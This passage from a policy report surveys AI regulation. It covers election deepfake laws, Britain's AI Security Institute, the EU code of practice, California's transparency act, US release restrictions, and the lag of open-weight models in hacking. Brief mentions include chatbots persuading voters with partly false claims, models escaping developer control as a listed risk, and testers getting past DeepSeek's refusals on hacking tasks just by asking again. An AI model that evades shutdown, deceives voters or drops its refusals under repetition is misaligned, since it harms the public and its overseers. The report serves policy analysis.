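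Responsibility then passes to the platforms. The EU's online safety law requires the largest ones to assess risks to elections. In the United States they mostly set their own policies, and twenty technology companies made voluntary promises about deceptive AI content before the 2024 elections. The US government also withdrew from part of the work in February 2025, when the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence. In most countries, nobody is responsible when a private chatbot conversation misleads a voter without breaking any law.

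One of the few exceptions applied in New Hampshire in January 2024. Two days before the state's presidential primary, the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged automated calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged thousands of voters to save their vote for November. The telecoms regulator, the FCC, soon confirmed that existing restrictions on automated calls cover AI voices, and later fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges, including voter suppression, in June 2025. The most effective response thus came from the telecoms regulator, under laws that do not mention elections.

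### Laws against faked election media

In 2019, Texas made it a crime to publish a deceptive fake video of a candidate within 30 days of an election. At least 28 American states had laws on AI-made election media by the end of 2025. A few ban certain fakes shortly before a vote, but most require the material to be labelled as artificial.

California went further in 2024, after Christopher Kohls posted a parody advert with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice. One law let people sue over deceptive election fakes and required parodies to carry a prominent label. Another required large platforms to remove or label such material. Kohls sued, and in August 2025 the federal judge John Mendez struck down both laws. He ruled that the first violated the right to free speech, because it covered too much and the government had less restrictive options, such as answering false speech with more speech. He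 ruled that the second conflicted with the 1996 federal law on platforms' liability.

The difficulty is older than AI. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled for a man convicted of lying about winning the Medal of Honor. Under the leading opinion, a statement does not lose its constitutional protection just because it is false, but the government may punish lies told to obtain money. American law therefore treats fraud and political deception in nearly opposite ways, even if the same cloned voice delivers both.

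Other democracies allow stricter limits on fakes in elections. South Korea bans AI-made fakes in election campaigning during the 90 days before a vote, with penalties of up to seven years in prison. Singapore passed a law in October 2024 against realistic fakes of candidates during an election period. Such bans can work quickly, but they give officials power over political speech when a government has the most reason to misuse it.

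All of these laws concern faked pictures, video and sound, but the persuasion researchers measured came from text, and the models did not need to impersonate anyone. A chatbot that makes 37 factual claims in a conversation, several of them wrong, would comply with nearly every election deepfake law.

### Would one measure serve both fields?

Labelling AI content has a different weakness in each area. A label would expose the central lie in an impersonation scam, and the Arup employee would not have paid a financial officer marked as artificial. But the criminals would not have added the label, and people can remove many watermarks or use a model that doesn't apply them. Honest political campaigns might comply, but knowing that an AI wrote a message may be irrelevant to an argument about taxes. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-made did not reduce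 their persuasive effect.

Identity checks are more promising for paid advertising. Google began verifying the buyers of American election adverts in 2018 and later extended identity checks to other advertisers. The same check can hinder both foreign propagandists and sellers of fake investments. Taiwan made such checks compulsory for online adverts in a 2024 anti-fraud law. Criminals can hire a real person to pass the check, but that costs money and leaves the police a suspect to trace.

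Extending the check to everyone who posts or sends a message would do more damage. The Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that Ohio could not ban anonymous campaign leaflets, and dissidents and abuse victims have good reasons to hide their names. A wider check also would not stop a chatbot company from slanting its own product, since users already know whose product it is. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could detect such a change by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and comparing the answers.

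Telephone networks offer a narrower control that serves both defences. American phone companies attach a digital signature to many calls to indicate whether the caller has a right to use the number displayed. Lingo Telecom gave the fake Biden calls the highest level of assurance, although they displayed a number belonging to a former Democratic party official. It agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more carefully. Proper checks by phone companies make it harder to impersonate a president or a bank, and they do not require the companies to judge what callers say.

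## Rules and institutions that cover AI across sectors

Refund rules and DNA screening take effect after someone has used a model. Since 2023, governments have also set up arrangements that apply to the model or its developer, so that one check can cover several kinds of harm. Four of these are a British testing institute, a European code of practice, a Californian transparency law, and an American scheme that gives the federal government access to models before release. The four cover different harms and give officials very different powers.

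### Britain's testing institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills, opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, said the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, who test models, study safeguards and advise ministers.

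AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how fragile this makes AISI's work. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. But Anthropic released three major models in ten weeks that autumn, so even a short interruption can mean that AISI doesn't test a model before its release.

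*Guardrails for growth* (2026), an inquiry by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any statutory right to examine models, any duty to report incidents and any power to halt a release. The government had once promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October 2026 the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Enforcing the clause against a company with no British assets could be as hard as collecting Ofcom's fines.

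For now, AISI's influence comes from its advice. In a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, it warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on November 30, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The same day, he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

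### Europe's list of systemic risks

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places legal duties on the developers of general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

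The code names four systemic risks that developers must always examine.

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** The model makes it easier to develop or use such weapons.
- **Loss of control:** People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** The model helps with large or sophisticated attacks on computers, including those that run essential services.
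- **Harmful manipulation:** The model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large groups, or of people who make important decisions.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. Before putting a model on the European market, they send the Commission a report on its risks and safeguards. They must report serious incidents, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within ten days for a death.

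The Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. It cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The code may have influenced companies before anyone could enforce it. Google agreed to sign it in July 2025, and in September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. Google may have planned this anyway, but the change shows how a shared list of harms can draw a developer's attention to one that no sector is responsible for.

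### California's transparency law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The Act also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

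The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also come from particular causes, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The studio that used Claude to run fake dating profiles would probably fall outside this definition.

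The Act holds companies to promises that they write themselves, so a company with vague or modest promises can comply more easily. An early dispute exposed this weakness. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that it had intended the framework to require them only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

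Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups therefore asked the Senate in September for binding government standards with independent audits, and asked Congress to let states keep stronger laws. The White House has opposed letting states do so since December 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to seek a federal law that would override state AI laws (Morrison Foerster, 2025). New York's law, which is similar to California's, is due to take effect in January 2027.

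### Washington's voluntary framework

Anthropic and OpenAI have submitted models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026) divides the order into two parts: one requires federal agencies to strengthen their own computer security, and the other lets developers volunteer their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before release.

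The order also sets up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of essential services can share information about software flaws and fixes. It explicitly creates no licensing requirement. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a new or existing law from Congress that authorized it, and the order cites no such law.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from offering its new models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12 and restored them on July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version. A company with millions of online customers can't easily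 tell which of them are foreign, which may be why everyone lost access.

Next, on June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Stratfor warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, blamed the confusion on a lack of preparation. He argued that the administration had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts it needed.

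The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". The secrecy makes it hard to tell how much danger the June restrictions prevented. But those restrictions do show that a government can halt a release within days, far faster than any sector has built a defence, and that it can do so under a law Congress wrote for another purpose.

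### Gaps in the coverage

| | AISI | EU code and AI Act | California | US framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, for catastrophes | Not the main focus |
| Hacking | Yes | Yes, on a large scale | Yes, for catastrophes | Yes, the main focus |
| Fraud | Yes | Not among the four named risks | Rarely | Not the main focus |
| Political persuasion | Studies it | Yes, as harmful manipulation | No | Not the main focus |
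| Access to models before release | Voluntary | Reports required; the Commission can also test models | Published reports only | Voluntary |
| Power to stop a release | None | Yes | None | None under the order, but officials used export controls |

Despite the scale of online fraud, only AISI names it as a priority, and AISI has no powers. The legal arrangements focus on disasters and on attacks that threaten national security. This is defensible, because a regulator that examined every harmful use of a model would have little time for the worst ones. But it leaves most of the work on fraud to banks, telecoms firms and their regulators.

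### How long to hold a model back

The Anthropic episode made a long-running dispute more practical. Thompson accepts that AI has so far affected jobs much as earlier technologies did, but fears that it could become dangerous in many new areas, including some that its developers have not foreseen. One reason is that AI may soon help to build better AI, whereas cars, Thompson writes, "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". On this view, the government may have to stop companies from selling some models. Limiting a model's release has one advantage over defending any single sector, because it can work against a danger that nobody has yet identified.

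Kapoor and Narayanan complain that Thompson does not say which limits he has in mind. In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe government action as more "extraordinary" the more it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The June ban did all three. Officials acted on potential security concerns, the ban burdened a developer and its customers, and the executive branch decided alone.

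Their practical objection is that a release limit depends on a single chokepoint. If somebody finds a cheaper way to train a capable model, the limit fails everywhere. To keep it working, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps also paid access to closed ones, and each new technology could bring demands for similar powers. The James Madison Institute argues that later administrations will inherit any chokepoint and use it for their own ends. The White House's request that companies keep models from British testers supports this worry, because it used informal influence to limit an ally's safety work.

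Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. It was already their main answer to catastrophic risks in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Defences spread across hospitals, schools, power companies and DNA suppliers do not all fail when one model leaks.

They admit that governments have not invested enough in this approach. Resilience needs money from legislators, cooperation between agencies and action by thousands of organisations, and American government has many points where someone can block a decision. Restricting an AI company is easier because a president can often act alone. This is a problem for their preferred policy, which depends on governments doing something they have done badly so far, but it does not make release limits any more durable.

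Toner agrees that an indefinite ban would fail, and explains why with a thought experiment about uranium. Suppose the amount needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could watch the large enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough soil, because soil contains traces of uranium. Similarly, an AI task that needed one of the world's best computing clusters may, within a couple of years, run on a laptop with a good graphics chip.

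Toner proposes using the adaptation buffer, the time before a new capability becomes widely available, to prepare for that capability. Governments could train the operators of essential services, use the newest models for work on defensive software, plan for recovery from a major cyberattack, and stockpile masks and other protective equipment. They could lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of the most capable models. They could also start preparing earlier by acting on forecasts and uplift trials instead of waiting until the capability exists. In Toner's view, AI's ability to help novices make known pathogens had already reached this stage.

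The three positions are closer than they seem. Toner supports limited delays, and Kapoor and Narayanan regard voluntary testing before release as a mild measure that could give defenders more time. They disagree mainly about what happens when the delay ends. A delay helps much more if defenders can finish something useful before it ends.

### Four to seven months in hacking

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how long such a delay might last for hacking. The testers compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. They counted the months between each open model's release and that of the closed model it most nearly matched.

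One set of tests had 70 short tasks, ranging from work a technically minded beginner could do to problems that usually require ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other tests were simulated attacks on whole networks. The main one has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Claude model that was seven months older. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stop because it can't keep track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

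Together, the tests indicate a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Lyptus Research separately estimated the lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. The open models were also cheaper to run. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of the short tasks, but the testers got past the refusals just by asking again.

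AISI did little to bring out the open models' full ability, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than estimated. It also did not test whether open models would soon match Mythos Preview's unusually large advance, which might take them longer. The figures do not cover biology or persuasion.

Open-weight models are still a serious problem for anyone trying to keep hacking skills from criminals by restricting American companies. If an open-weight model from another country can match a closed one within seven months, a longer ban on the closed model mostly affects its lawful users, including defenders. A government could try to restrict open-weight models too, but it has little control over foreign developers and none over copies already downloaded. Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that such controls gain a few months at most fits this evidence well.

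For resilience, a buffer of four to seven months is long enough to patch important software, warn banks or rehearse a hospital's emergency plan, but too short to replace old medical scanners or pass most laws. Those slower measures have to begin before the dangerous model appears. Anthropic's list still showed nearly all of the flaws reported by Project Glasswing as unfixed after seven months, and the new American rules on DNA screening take almost a year to phase in.

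Defenders keep one advantage during and after the lag, a more capable model. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, when an open-weight model catches up with today's best closed model, the newest closed model will handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Toner thinks having the newest model will only partly protect defenders from attackers with an older one, though some people conclude that it always will, and somebody still has to install the repairs.

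### One team and four emergencies

A buffer can also be too short because several sectors need the same people. Suppose a government has one team of AI specialists that can help a sector prepare for a new threat in six months. The team can work with only one sector at a time, and four sectors need it.

| Sector | Wait if threats arrive six months apart | Wait if all arrive together |
|---|---|---|
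| Hospitals | 0 months | 0 months |
| Banks | 0 months | 6 months |
| DNA suppliers | 0 months | 12 months |
| Election offices | 0 months | 18 months |
| **Average** | **0 months** | **9 months** |

The team does the same 24 months of work in both cases. When the threats arrive six months apart, it finishes with one sector just as the next needs help. When they arrive together, election offices wait 18 months before the team starts helping them. If the threats arrive *g* months apart, with *g* between zero and six, the average wait is 1.5 × (6 − *g*) months, so a two-month gap means an average wait of six months.

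The wait matters more if open-weight models let attackers use each new capability a fixed time after the first warning. If that time is seven months, all four sectors are ready in time when the threats arrive separately, but only the hospitals are when the threats arrive together. In that case, the banks are exposed for five months, the DNA suppliers for 11 and the election offices for 17, a total of 33 months. If the time is four months, total exposure is eight months when the threats arrive separately and 44 when they arrive together.

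A second team would cut the average wait from nine months to three. If lessons carried over between sectors and cut every job after the first from six months to three, the average wait with one team would fall to 6.75 months.

These numbers are invented, and they apply only to work that the sectors share. A virologist cannot secure a bank's network, so sectors will not share most of their specialists. The most likely shortage is of people who test models, interpret new warnings and advise several ministries. AISI's staff fit this description, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching them by adding jobs such as funding research or spreading AI through the public sector. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Britain is also preparing for major incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and more widely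 than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

### Work that stays with the sectors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts wrote for governments, says safeguards on models will probably fail in some cases. It therefore recommends resilience measures that help society resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. These include stronger critical infrastructure, DNA screening, tools that detect AI-made content, and institutions that can respond to new threats. The report adds that evidence on how well many of these measures work is still limited.

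If a central institute discovers that a model can break into a certain kind of network, it can warn every sector at once. But it does not know which of a hospital's machines are keeping patients alive and which can safely go offline for repairs.

Other sectors also have jobs that only their own organisations can do. A bank has to decide whether to hold a customer's payment while the customer is still on the phone. A DNA supplier has to judge whether a laboratory has a plausible reason for its order. Election officials have to correct a false message about polling hours before the polls close, and they need voters to trust them already. These tasks depend on records, legal powers and relationships the organisations have built up over years.

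Sectors are often poorly equipped for this work. The Tony Blair Institute sees merit in leaving AI to existing regulators because they understand how people use it in their fields, but it finds that many lack money, powers and technical knowledge. A central body can supply some of that knowledge. In two pilots, the British government used advanced AI models to find and fix more than 1,000 potential flaws in its own systems, and it now plans to extend the work.

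Britain's recent budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten security rules for health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and outside IT providers, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill does not yet cover central government. After an attack in November, apparently carried out with the help of AI, forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline, ministers promised to review whether the new rules should also apply to government services.
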